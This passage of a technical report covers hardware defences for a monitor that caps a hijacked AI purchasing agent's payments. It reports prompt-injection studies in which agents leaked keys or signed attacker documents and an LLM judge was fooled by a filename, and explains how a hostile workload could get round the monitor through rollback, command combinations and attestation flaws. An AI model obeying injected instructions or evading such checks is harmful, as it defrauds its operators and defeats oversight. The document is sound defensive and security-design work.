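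Suppliers are also adapting other software and equipment. *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026) reports that Wind River is porting its VxWorks operating system to CHERI on RISC-V, an open processor design, after an earlier port to Morello. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) listed four British projects due to start in April 2026, including one for a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations.

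For larger machines, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, still describe CHERI as available only on research hardware. They ran databases on Morello and measured slowdowns of 20 to 60%, compared with about 10% for MTE on a commercial server. The CHERI slowdown comes mainly from pointers doubling in size, so caches hold half as many. Linked lists, which consist largely of pointers, slow down more than compact tree structures. Morello is a prototype, and a later chip could reduce these slowdowns.

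The slowdown hardly matters for a monitor. If a decision takes 100 microseconds on an ordinary processor, an extra 60% brings it to 160 microseconds, while the agent waits seconds for each reply from the model. Porting the agent's software is the bigger obstacle, since its interpreters, browsers and libraries would all have to run on the new machine.

Little has been published on using CHERI for AI agents. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) both cite CHERI papers, which suggests that researchers on agent security know of it, but the citations don't show that anyone has run an agent on it. SecurityBrief UK reports that SCI is building a processor with on-device AI. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argues that capability systems lost out because of their cost rather than any lack of merit, and that agents make them practical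 again. That may be true of capabilities in software, but for the hardware, nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, in which a hostile agent attacks a monitor in a CHERI compartment.

### Where the protection stops

Capabilities are hard to revoke because a program can store copies anywhere its own capabilities permit, and the system has to find and invalidate all of them. *Biting the CHERI bullet* states that there were no plans to build protection against outdated pointers into CHERI. But Watson and colleagues have already described such protection for ordinary programs on CheriBSD, a CHERI edition of the FreeBSD operating system, and both *PICASSO* (2026) and *FRESCO* (2026) propose ways to make it scale.

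The purchasing agent can mostly avoid the problem because the monitor reads the stop flag on every call. Once an employee sets the flag, the monitor refuses calls made with any copy of the workload's sealed capability, so the company doesn't need to revoke it. If the workload had direct access to the counter, setting the flag wouldn't block that access.

A capability that reaches the wrong program is a more serious failure. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, found that capabilities leaked by system software let malicious code escape its compartment on both operating systems. The proof about Morello's instruction set doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover whether the software gave out the right capabilities. Ordinary data can leak too. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that CHERI doesn't stop a program from reading old data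 left in memory it is allowed to access. If the monitor gives the workload a buffer that held the signing key and hasn't been wiped, the workload can read the key.

The signing key is also exposed to side channels. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and execute them early. A wrong guess can leave traces in the cache even after the processor discards the result. *FRESCO* lists safe speculation and side-channel resistance among the extensions that researchers have explored, so a CHERI chip may not include them.

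CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from their threat model. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) simulated such attacks in an emulator by flipping bits in capabilities or making the processor skip a check. All four kinds of attack she tried succeeded with one or two precisely aimed faults. Faults are harder to aim with real equipment, so these counts are a lower bound on the effort. But Schreyer notes that some faults don't need physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory in a pattern that disturbs neighbouring cells, and a hostile workload might be able to do that. She recommends error-correcting memory, authentication codes on capabilities and repeated checks.

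Devices such as network cards and AI accelerators can also bypass the processor, because they often read and write main memory directly. *TechReport* specifies that every such write must clear the tags of the memory it overwrites. Otherwise a device could alter the bits of a capability and leave its tag valid. Even a device whose writes clear tags can overwrite the counter if it uses plain addresses and nothing limits which addresses it can reach. The machine therefore needs a separate unit, outside the workload's control, that restricts each device to certain memory. CHERI's tags do not cover an accelerator's own memory.

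CHERI doesn't protect the monitor from the host, because the operating system and hypervisor hold wider capabilities than any program they start. It also doesn't prevent rollback of the counter once the monitor stores it on a disk. CHERI has no built-in attestation, so the company's bank can't use it to verify which monitor is running.

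## Hardware security modules and secure coprocessors

The company can protect the counter from the host and from rollback, which CHERI doesn't do, by moving it to a separate, sealed computer. A hardware security module (HSM) is a computer of this kind built to hold keys. A secure coprocessor is a programmable version that can run its owner's rules in the same device as the keys.

### Use without possession

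The purchasing agent needs signatures but not the signing key. An HSM can generate the key internally and never release it. Many programs use HSMs through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands. A program opens a session, looks up a key and receives a handle, which is a number that stands for the key during that session. The program sends the handle and the data to be signed, and the module returns a signature.

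Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, compare keeping an agent's keys in a hardware security module (HSM) with the usual ways of storing them in software. Any tool that the agent calls can read a key in a plain file. A software vault stores the key elsewhere but sends it to the program that needs it, so a copy of that program's memory made during use would include the key. With an HSM, the program's memory contains only a handle that refers to the key and is useless outside the session.

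Someone who can only call the module can't sign anything more once the company unplugs it, while a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing. But a hijacked agent could collect signed payment orders before the module is unplugged and send them to the bank later, so each order should carry an expiry time.

### The IBM 4758

The founding design is the IBM 4758, which went on sale in 1997 as a card for ordinary computers. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes it as a complete small computer, with a 66 MHz processor, working memory, encryption circuits and a random-number generator. The card keeps its secrets in a small battery-powered memory chip.

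Several layers of fine conducting grid, embedded in a hard filling, wrap around the card. The conductors are nonmetallic and closely resemble the filling, so it is hard to drill through without breaking one. When a circuit detects a break, it connects the memory chip's power supply to ground, which erases the secrets without waiting for the processor to act. This circuit keeps running on battery power when the card has no other power.

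An attacker could try to stop the erasure instead. A very cold memory chip keeps its contents after losing power, so a sensor triggers the erasure before the chip gets that cold. Radiation can have a similar effect, so the card has a sensor for that too. A value that stays in the same place for a long time can leave a permanent imprint, so the software periodically inverts the stored bits. Smith and Weingart nevertheless write that no provably tamper-proof system exists.

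The card's designers also assumed that any code an owner can replace might behave arbitrarily badly. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains how hardware locks limit the damage. As the card starts, control passes from the built-in loader to the operating system and then to the application. At each stage, a separate processor advances a lock that makes earlier code read-only and hides earlier secrets. Only a reset reverses the lock. An attacker who exploited a bug in a payment program could therefore obtain the payment key but couldn't use the bug to rewrite the loader, and the company could still install a repaired program.

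Smith and Weingart give the example of an electronic wallet, which is close to what the purchasing agent's company needs. The wallet program stores a private key and a balance in the battery-backed memory. The card must destroy the key if it is physically attacked, and only the program may change the balance. The card can also prove to an outsider which program it is running, using a key that it generated in the factory and that the manufacturer certified.

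The battery-backed memory is small, so the card can encrypt larger data and store it on the host. The payee list's history could be stored this way, but the counter should stay in the card's memory, because the host could return an old encrypted copy.

This protection makes the card easier to lose, because cold storage or a mishandled battery change erases it as thoroughly as an attack does. IBM's support team decided not to make erased cards usable again, so the company would need a spare module. If it restores the spare from a backup, the backed-up counter may be out of date, so the spare should treat today's 500 euros as already spent.

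### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's current standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test a module, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues a certificate at one of four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; a software library can qualify |
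| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case that erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Smith and Weingart distrusted seals because a skilled attacker might open a device, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The owner who should report a broken seal may also be the attacker. Smith, Perez and colleagues recount in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate, under the earlier standard FIPS 140-1.

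A certificate applies to a particular version of a module, used in its approved mode. It covers the module's security features, including its algorithms, key handling, login and physical protection. It doesn't cover the program that calls the module or the company's rules about what to sign, so a Level 4 module that signs every payment order it receives is working as certified. If the owner loads a payment program into the module, whether the certificate still applies depends on the product.

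### A key that cannot be copied can still be misused

Sambrook and Sovio tested copying and misuse of a private key separately. They told three language models to follow all instructions, then planted instructions in documents that the agents had to read. When the key was in an ordinary file, the agents revealed it in 8 of 36 runs. With a keystore, there was no file to reveal. But when the agents could call the keystore without further checks, they signed the attacker's choice of document in 18 of 108 runs, and the keystore could not distinguish those requests from legitimate ones.

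Early cryptocurrency exchanges showed the same confusion. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, they let their online wallets sign whatever network-connected systems submitted, and many of the well-known thefts trace back to this practice.

Suppose the purchasing agent's company has 80,000 euros in its account and takes three days to notice an attack. In one design, the monitor runs under its own account on the agent's machine and checks the limit, the payee list and the counter. It then sends the order to the module, which signs any order it receives. If the workload takes over the kernel, it can use the monitor's session to call the module directly and empty the account with a single signed order.

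A bank limit of 500 euros per order would barely help. The workload would need 160 signatures to empty the account, and even the slow security chip that Sambrook and Sovio tried takes only about a third of a second for each, so the theft would take less than a minute.

In the other design, the module holds the limit, the payee list, the counter and a clock. It accepts only an amount and a payee number, builds the payment order itself, stores the new total and then signs. A hostile caller can send as many requests as it likes, but over *T* days it can spend at most

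> 500 × (⌈*T*⌉ + 1) euros,

where ⌈*T*⌉ is *T* rounded up. The extra 500 euros arise because an attack can begin just before midnight and so touch one more calendar day. Three days of undetected attack cost at most 2,000 euros, all of it paid to approved suppliers.

| Where the checks run | Workload can call only the monitor | Workload controls the machine's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, list and counter outside the module | 2,000 euros, approved payees | 80,000 euros, anyone |
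| Limit and list inside, counter on the machine's disk | 2,000 euros, approved payees | 80,000 euros, approved payees |
| Limit, list and counter inside | 2,000 euros, approved payees | 2,000 euros, approved payees |

If only the counter is stored outside the module, the workload restores this morning's file after every 500 euros spent. The module then applies the correct limit to an outdated total 160 times.

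The module has to build the order itself to enforce a limit on the amount. To save time, the host often computes a document's hash and sends only that for signing, and the module can't tell from a hash whether an order is for 120 euros or 80,000.

The company must also be able to change the list and set the stop flag. The 4758 accepts new code only with a signature from the officer who owns that layer of software, and a payment program could similarly require an officer's signature to add a payee. The officer's key would have to be on a smart card or another machine that the workload can't use.

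### Permitted commands that combine badly

A module can check every command correctly and still allow a forbidden result. In the early 2000s, Mike Bond, Ross Anderson and Jolyon Clulow found many such failures in the command sets of commercial modules. None of the attacks required opening the case.

A well-known example uses two commands, "wrap" and "decrypt". Wrap encrypts one key under another so that the owner can move it to a second module, and decrypt turns encrypted data back into plaintext. If one key is allowed both uses, a caller can have the module wrap a secret key under it, then submit the result as ordinary data to decrypt, and the module will return the secret key in readable form. The remedy is to forbid any key from having both uses and to mark the most important keys as never exportable.

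The purchasing agent's module could acquire a similar flaw if the company added a "cancel" command that restores the allowance for an order the agent no longer needs. The agent could request an order for 500 euros, keep the signed order, cancel it and request another. Each call is legitimate, but by repeating them the agent can collect enough signed orders to empty the account. The module should restore the allowance only after the bank confirms, in a signed message, that it will never pay the order.

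Such combinations are easier to rule out in a small command set. A payment module with one command for the agent and three or four for staff is small enough for the complete analysis that the 1972 study demanded, while a general-purpose module with a hundred commands is probably too large.

### Committing to a document before the agent reads

Sambrook and Sovio's own design adds checks in front of the keystore, with five layers in all.

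1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, so an unknown program can't ask for a signature.
2. Each conversation gets a session with an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. The session also fixes the user's exact request before the agent reads anything else.
3. Fixed rules check the tool, the remaining number of signatures and the document's hash. They also mark any session in which the agent has fetched a web page.
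4. A second language model, the judge, compares the call with the user's request. It receives details such as the file name but none of the document's text.
5. The keystore signs.

The main protection is a hash check. Before the agent starts, the operator computes the hash of the approved document and registers it through a command that isn't available to the agent. If the agent later submits any other document, the hashes differ and the program rejects it in under a millisecond. The result depends only on the hashes, so it is the same however an attacker persuaded the agent.

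With the hash registered, the agents signed none of the attacker's documents in the same 108 runs. Including the attempts to steal a key, the attack success rate fell from 18.1% to 0% of 144 runs (95% confidence interval up to 2.6%). The checks blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks the models attempted. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model that had resisted nearly every attack on its own.

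Often the operator can't name the document in advance, as when the user says "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing". The program then sends every signing request to a person and refuses any that nobody answers in time. With this protection, two models that had signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of runs signed it in none of 30 runs each.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody answered the requests in the attack tests and so the program refused them all. In the legitimate tasks, the test program approved requests automatically. The experiment shows that requests wait for a person, but nobody had to tell a false document from a real one, and a tired employee might well approve a false one.

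The judge approved all 264 signing calls in the inbox tests because the user had named no document to compare them with. When the user had named "contract.txt", the judge stopped every attempt to sign a file called "appendix_b.txt" but none of the 60 attempts to sign a file the attacker had called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio report the judge's failures as a central finding and don't rely on it for any guarantee.

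They suggest extending the method to payments by committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would work for an employee who already knows the stationer is owed 120 euros, but it fits the purchasing agent less well because finding the price is part of its job. The purchasing agent also reads suppliers' web pages all day, and the design sends every signature to a person once the agent has fetched a web page.

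The first four layers run as ordinary software on the host, so the checks happen outside the module. Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised kernel from their threat model. They also warn that a shell command could use the same key through the computer's standard signing tools and skip every check, so the agent needs its own key and a machine that blocks such access. The attack tests used a software imitation of an HSM. The researchers tested one physical security chip for compatibility and speed, but no physical HSM. This matters little for the hash check, which works the same way with any keystore, but the results don't show how well the design resists tampering.

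### A broker in software

A program can offer the agent the same interface without special hardware. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that runs as a separate process and holds the agent's passwords and keys. The agent asks for permission to perform a type of action and receives a handle tied to its session. The agent then submits the details of the action, and the broker checks them, adds the secret and performs the action itself. For a web request, the broker can restrict the destination, the method and the form of the content.

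CapSeal's broker suits many credentials better than an HSM does. A web service often requires the secret access key itself in each request, so a module that never releases the key is no use unless it also makes the connection. The broker does this, and it can check more about each request than a module that only signs.

In the web request tests, prompts that asked for the access key got it every time from two systems that gave the agent direct access, and never from CapSeal. The misuse tests can't show whether the broker prevents unauthorised use of credentials, because no system allowed any, even without the broker. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.2 to a remote command.

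Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with administrator rights on the machine from their threat model. Such an attacker can read the keys from the broker's memory, whereas an HSM would still protect them. If the agent is confined to its process, the broker probably protects the company better than an HSM that signs any request it receives. The company needs an HSM that enforces the signing rules internally if the agent controls the kernel.

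### A counter inside the module at large scale

WhatsApp's backup system keeps a rule and its counter inside HSMs. A user's phone encrypts the message history with a random 256-bit key. The user protects that key with a password, and the company's Backup Key Vault stores the protected key so that the user can recover it after losing the phone.

People choose weak passwords, so the vault must limit guessing. Someone with unlimited attempts would need at most a million to guess a password of six random digits, but with ten attempts their chance of success would be one in 100,000. Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021) says the vault makes the key permanently inaccessible after a limited number of failures. If an ordinary server kept the count, its administrator could reset it and continue guessing.

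WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021) says that when a phone asks for its key, the vault lowers the number of remaining attempts before it replies, so an attacker who cuts the connection after seeing the reply has still used up an attempt. For the same reason, the purchasing agent's monitor stores the new total before signing. A successful login resets the count, according to a presentation by WhatsApp. The phone can prove that the user knows the password without revealing the password to the vault.

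The vault can also survive the loss of a module, because it keeps copies of its data in five data centres and works as long as a majority of them are available. Any two majorities share at least one copy, so the vault can always find the latest count, provided that no module reverts to an old state.

Davies, Faller and colleagues (2023) published the first formal analysis of WhatsApp's backup protocol and confirmed that it strongly protects passwords and messages. They also found that a corrupted server could, under certain conditions, make more password guesses than earlier analysis suggested. NCC Group's *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), an audit based mostly on code review, excluded the HSM manufacturer's own software, so users still have to trust that software.

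Users also need to know that they are talking to the real modules. WhatsApp builds the vault's public key into its app. Messenger receives keys over the network, signed by both Meta and an outside company, Cloudflare, according to Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026). Meta now promises to publish evidence of how it installs each new group of modules.

### Where a module stops helping

Many modules offer only a fixed set of commands, with no way to add a daily limit. Others are programmable, but few buyers seem to program them. In a mailing-list message, *Secure peripheral cards*, Smith (2002) regretted that IBM sold the 4758 mainly as a device for faster encryption. Dyer and colleagues admit that the 4758's programming interface should have been more familiar to developers. They add that the sealed package traps heat, which limits how fast the parts inside can run.

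A security module's speed matters little to a company that places a few orders a day, but it matters more when many agents share one device. On the security chip that Sambrook and Sovio tested, 67 of 100 requests failed when 20 agents signed at once, mostly because sessions expired while requests waited. The chip is much cheaper and slower than a dedicated HSM, so a company with many agents should test the speed of its own module.

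A module also can't determine whether a purchase makes sense. It can compare an amount with a limit and a payee with a list, but it has no record of how much toner the office has. A language model could try to assess that, but an attacker could mislead it, as happened with the judge in Sambrook and Sovio's tests.

Finally, the module controls only the actions that need its key. Without any signature from the module, a hijacked agent can still email a confidential price to a competitor, delete the company's files or order goods from a supplier that invoices a month later.

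## Trusted platform modules, attestation and rollback

A hardware security module is an extra purchase, but most business computers already contain a much cheaper device, the trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM is a small security chip, or firmware that does the same job. It can hold a few keys, sign with them and record which software the machine started. According to Unmitigated Risk, the TPM's designers wanted to expose malicious programs that security software can't see because they load before the operating system.

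### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the kernel. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the result, called a measurement, to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM then extends one of its registers:

> new value = H(old value || measurement),

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register, and these registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

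A toy hash function on two-digit numbers shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Register | With an altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 7 × 41 + 17 = 304, so 04 | 62 | 7 × 41 + 62 = 349, so 49 |
| Kernel | 88 | 7 × 4 + 88 = 116, so 16 | 88 | 7 × 49 + 88 = 431, so 31 |

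The kernel is the same in both runs, but the final value is 31 instead of 16. The altered loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the loader ran. With the toy function, the loader could still bring the register back to 16 by reporting a false measurement of 73 for the kernel, since 7 × 49 + 73 = 416. With a real 256-bit hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

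Nothing measures the code that makes the first measurement. If an attacker replaces that code, the replacement can report the hash of the original firmware, so manufacturers put the first measuring code where it is hard to change.

### Secure boot and sealing

Secure boot stops the altered loader from running, which measured boot doesn't do. Each stage checks the signature on the next and doesn't start it if the signature is wrong. A machine can use both methods. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the service that runs AI models on WhatsApp messages, describes NVIDIA processors that check NVIDIA's signature on their firmware before running it and also measure it for later inspection. The measurement helps detect outdated software, which may have a known security hole and still carry a valid signature, because its hash differs from the current version's.

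Sealing encrypts a key so that the TPM will decrypt it only while the register holds a chosen value. The company seals the bank signing key to the value 16. If the altered loader runs, the register ends at 31 and the TPM will not decrypt the key. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, uses sealed keys in this way. A legitimate update also changes the register, so the company has to seal the key to the new value before installing the update, or keep a recovery copy somewhere safe.

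### Why a TPM can't be the monitor

Once the right software has started, the TPM releases the key into main memory, and payment requests never pass through the TPM, even when the purchasing agent asks to pay 400 euros with the counter at 450. If the workload takes over the kernel an hour later, it can read the key from memory while the register still holds 16. Linux can also measure programs as it starts them, but altering a program already in memory adds no measurement.

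The company could leave the signing key inside the TPM and have it sign each order, so that the workload can't copy the key. But the TPM doesn't run its owner's programs, so it can't check the daily limit and is no safer than a security module that signs any order.

A TPM therefore supports a monitor but is not itself a monitor. It can withhold a key until the right monitor has started, give outsiders evidence of what software started, and store a number that helps detect old files.

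A rented virtual machine's TPM is usually emulated in software. Unmitigated Risk explains that cloud providers can't practically supply a chip for each virtual machine. Whoever controls the software that hosts the emulated TPM also controls the TPM.

### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the company keeps its signing key on a key server in the office and runs the monitor on another machine. The key server should release the key only to the proper monitor.

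1. The key server sends the monitor's machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The monitor creates a new key pair and asks the chip for a report covering the register values, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
3. The chip signs the report with its attestation key, which has a certificate from the manufacturer.
4. The key server checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the register values with its reference values, a list of the values it accepts.
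5. It decides whether to trust the machine. Its policy may add conditions, such as a minimum firmware version.
6. If the machine passes, the server encrypts the signing key with the public key from the report, and only the monitor can decrypt it.

Confidential virtual machines use much the same steps, but the report comes from the processor. The report can be trusted only if the attestation key stays secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from some processors. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's article, explains that the last step is needed in practice because cloud machines start and stop all the time, so long-lived secrets have to reach new machines safely.

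The comparison in step 4 identifies a program by its contents. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that a modified service can keep its old name but can't reproduce the approved measurements.

Real systems have failed at several of these steps. According to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, the open-source attestation tool Keylime used a fixed number in place of the random one, so someone with full control of a monitored machine could reuse old reports. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a since-patched flaw in Constellation, a product for running groups of confidential machines. Constellation's reports tied a machine's public key to the right TPM but not to the register values, so an insider at the cloud provider could add their own machine to a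 customer's group.

The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's AI service before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the service loaded some settings after the measurement, which could make it run an attacker's code while its attestation report still passed. The service also relied on the patch level reported by the firmware instead of the reliable figure in AMD's signed certificate. Its attestation reports contained no random number from the user's phone, so someone who broke into one machine once could have reused that machine's report indefinitely.

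Meta fixed all of these. Of the 28 problems, it resolved 16 completely and 4 partly, and left 8 minor ones unresolved. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than attestation itself, but expects other teams to repeat the mistakes.

### Keeping reference values current

Manufacturers shipped TPMs in millions of computers, but few organisations check the TPMs' reports. Unmitigated Risk says this is because nobody built a way to distribute and maintain the reference values at scale. It cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents named checking attestation as their top challenge.

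If a company's machines use 4 firmware versions, 3 boot loaders and 10 kernels, the register can have 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 legitimate final values. The verifier can instead ask for a log of the separate measurements, recompute the register from the log, and check each entry against its own list, which needs only 4 + 3 + 10 = 17 reference values. But someone still has to supply these values and replace them after every update, and Unmitigated Risk reports that vendors publish very few.

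Meta can do this for WhatsApp because it controls the whole software stack. It releases a new base image every week, and approval of an image expires after some weeks. Cloudflare keeps a log of each release's hash, and phones reject software that isn't in the log. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours.

Researchers learn little from an approved hash unless they can inspect the software it identifies. To connect the hash to source code, they have to rebuild exactly the same image, and Trail of Bits found that fully reproducible builds are still difficult to achieve.

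A small company could hardly maintain such a list for the purchasing agent's own machine, because tools and packages there change all the time. A separate monitor with few parts might need only a handful of new values a year.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows which software the machine started, but not whether that software is correct. A monitor with a bug that lets it accept a payment of minus 400 euros still has a stable hash, and the key server will approve it every time if that hash is on its list.

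Even a fresh report relies on measurements from start-up, so a monitor still passes if an intruder has taken it over since then. Restarting the machine, as Meta regularly does with its virtual machines, removes an intruder who exists only in memory, but the intruder may return through the same bug.

A report can also authenticate a public key without showing that the private key is hard to guess. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that let some forms of a random-number instruction return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They also warn that evidence about an agent's technical state doesn't establish that anyone can govern it. Governing it also depends on whether its permissions fit the task, whether someone is responsible for its actions and whether people can still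 intervene.

An attestation report on the whole purchasing agent would identify the model but not show how it will behave. Attesting the monitor is more useful because its rules limit payments whatever the model does.

### Reports that come from the wrong machine

A client also needs to know that the report comes from the machine at the other end of its connection. Many systems send the report over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, often in the opening handshake, where the two sides agree on keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that a valid identity and valid evidence aren't enough if they belong to different endpoints.

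Two formal analyses found that existing protocols don't guarantee this. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both protocols check what software a server runs but not whose server it is, so a client can be diverted to a different machine that appears to run the same software. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, assumes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. Compromising one machine could then endanger every client that relies on these protocols.

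The other finding concerns relay, in which a client accepts a report from one machine while it exchanges data with another. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. The methods use the client's random numbers, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or combinations of these. All seven failed in a model that assumes the server's private key for the connection has leaked from the protected machine.

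The analysis applies to Meta's service for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, products from Cocos AI and Privasys, and a trial implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI engineers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the result and plan a stronger binding. They stress that the attacker must first extract a key from the protected machine, which the hardware is designed to prevent.

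According to Sardar and colleagues, the Consortium's code was archived in July 2026, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory the same month. Privasys published its own advisory in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues still lists Meta's service and Contrast as vulnerable. The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes one of the seven methods, a report that covers the client's random number and the server's public key.

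The draft comes from the researchers who found the problem, and no standards body has endorsed it. Press coverage went further than the evidence. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* treats diversion and relay as one problem. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing, so it has a commercial interest in that reading, but the reading fits the results. In slides from March, Sardar (2026) lists no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, although this does not prove that none exist.

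The assumption of a leaked key also deserves some weight, because a customer who uses attestation to guard against a partly broken machine can't assume that all the machine's secrets are safe. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers diversion a threat only when it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically, and proposes checking which organisation the machine belongs to. The purchasing agent's company could do this with a list of its own machines' chip identities. Its key server would check that list along with the reference values, and would send the signing key only after receiving a report bound to the completed connection.

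### An old copy of the counter

Attestation doesn't reveal that the right monitor has loaded an old copy of its encrypted counter file. Sealing the file's key in the TPM doesn't prevent this rollback, because the register still holds 16 when the host restores this morning's copy and restarts the monitor. The agent then gets another 500 euros. Memory on some servers has a similar weakness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a small hardware device to discard writes, so the processor read old data that still decrypted correctly.

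A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only increase, and many TPMs provide one. Before each payment, the monitor increases the number, writes it into the file beside the new spending total, and then signs. When the monitor restarts, it accepts the file only if the two numbers match, so it would reject an old file containing 3 if the TPM holds 8.

The order of these steps matters because the host can hide spending if the monitor saves its file before it raises the TPM's number. For example, if the TPM holds 7 and today's spending is 350 euros, the monitor handles a payment of 10 euros by saving file 8 with a total of 360. The host then cuts the power. The TPM still holds 7, so the host can restart the monitor from file 7. The agent now pays 110 euros, the monitor saves another file 8 with a total of 460, and the TPM moves to 8. At the next restart the host supplies the earlier file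 8. The recorded total is then 100 euros too low, so the agent can spend that amount again.

Raising the number first prevents this, because the monitor never uses the same number for two files. A power cut between the two steps leaves the TPM's number one higher than the newest file's, which looks just like a rollback. The monitor can treat today's 500 euros as spent and resume tomorrow, once staff have sent it the current payee list. A hostile program that can reach the TPM might also raise the number to cause such a stoppage, but it gains no money.

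A system can also keep the latest number outside the machine, either in a remote ledger (a record on a separate service) or in copies on several machines. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Where the latest number is | Time per update | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the machine's TPM | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Very little, since the chip is already there | Its memory wears out, and the number is lost if the chip fails |
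| Remote ledger | About a millisecond within a building, 100 or more between continents | A second service and someone trustworthy to run it | No connection, no payments |
| Replicated counters | As long as the slowest copy the monitor has to wait for | Several machines, preferably under different administrators | An attacker may roll back several copies together |

Wear matters only for busy systems. If a chip's memory allows 100,000 writes, one payment a second uses them up in 28 hours, while 20 payments a day would take more than 13 years. A virtual TPM has a worse problem because its counter may be in an ordinary file on the host, and the host can then roll back the counter and the protected state together. A remote ledger that the host can't alter avoids this, and Airlock uses an external ledger for its own records.

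Replicated counters need enough overlap between the copies that the monitor writes and the copies it later reads. With *n* copies, if the monitor writes to *w* and reads from *r*, at least *w* + *r* − *n* copies take part both times. The monitor accepts the highest number it finds with its own signature. To survive *k* copies that someone has rolled back, it needs

> *w* + *r* − *n* > *k*.

With five copies and a simple majority of three, a write and a later read can have only one copy in common, so rolling back that copy may be enough to hide the write. Writing to four copies and reading from four guarantees an overlap of at least three, which survives two rollbacks. But payments then stop as soon as two copies are offline.

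For the purchasing agent, the simplest remote ledger may be the bank, which already records what it paid out today. After a restart, the monitor could send the bank a fresh random number and ask for a signed total. That total leaves out any orders the monitor has signed but the bank hasn't yet received, so the monitor would have to wait until those orders expire before relying on the total.

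## Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A TPM can withhold the signing key until the right monitor has started, but it then releases the key into main memory, where the host can read it. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines, both called trusted execution environments (TEEs), also protect the key in memory. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps the operating system and hypervisor out of it while the program runs.

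Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The purchasing agent has none of these roles, although it runs on the customer's side of the boundary.

### How the processor shuts out the host

Suppose the monitor and its counter are in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server. The details vary by manufacturer, but the sequence is roughly as follows.

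1. The host asks for a new protected machine, and the chip generates a random encryption key for it. The key stays in the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory chips. Software can't read it.
2. The host hands over pages of memory. For each page, an ownership table records the owner and the address at which the owner expects to find the page.
3. The chip measures the starting contents for the attestation report, and the machine starts.
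4. When the monitor stores its counter, the memory controller encrypts the value on its way to the memory chips. It decrypts the value when the monitor reads it back.
5. If the host tries to write to the page, the processor finds a different owner in the table and refuses. An attempt to read the page produces an error or ciphertext, depending on the design.
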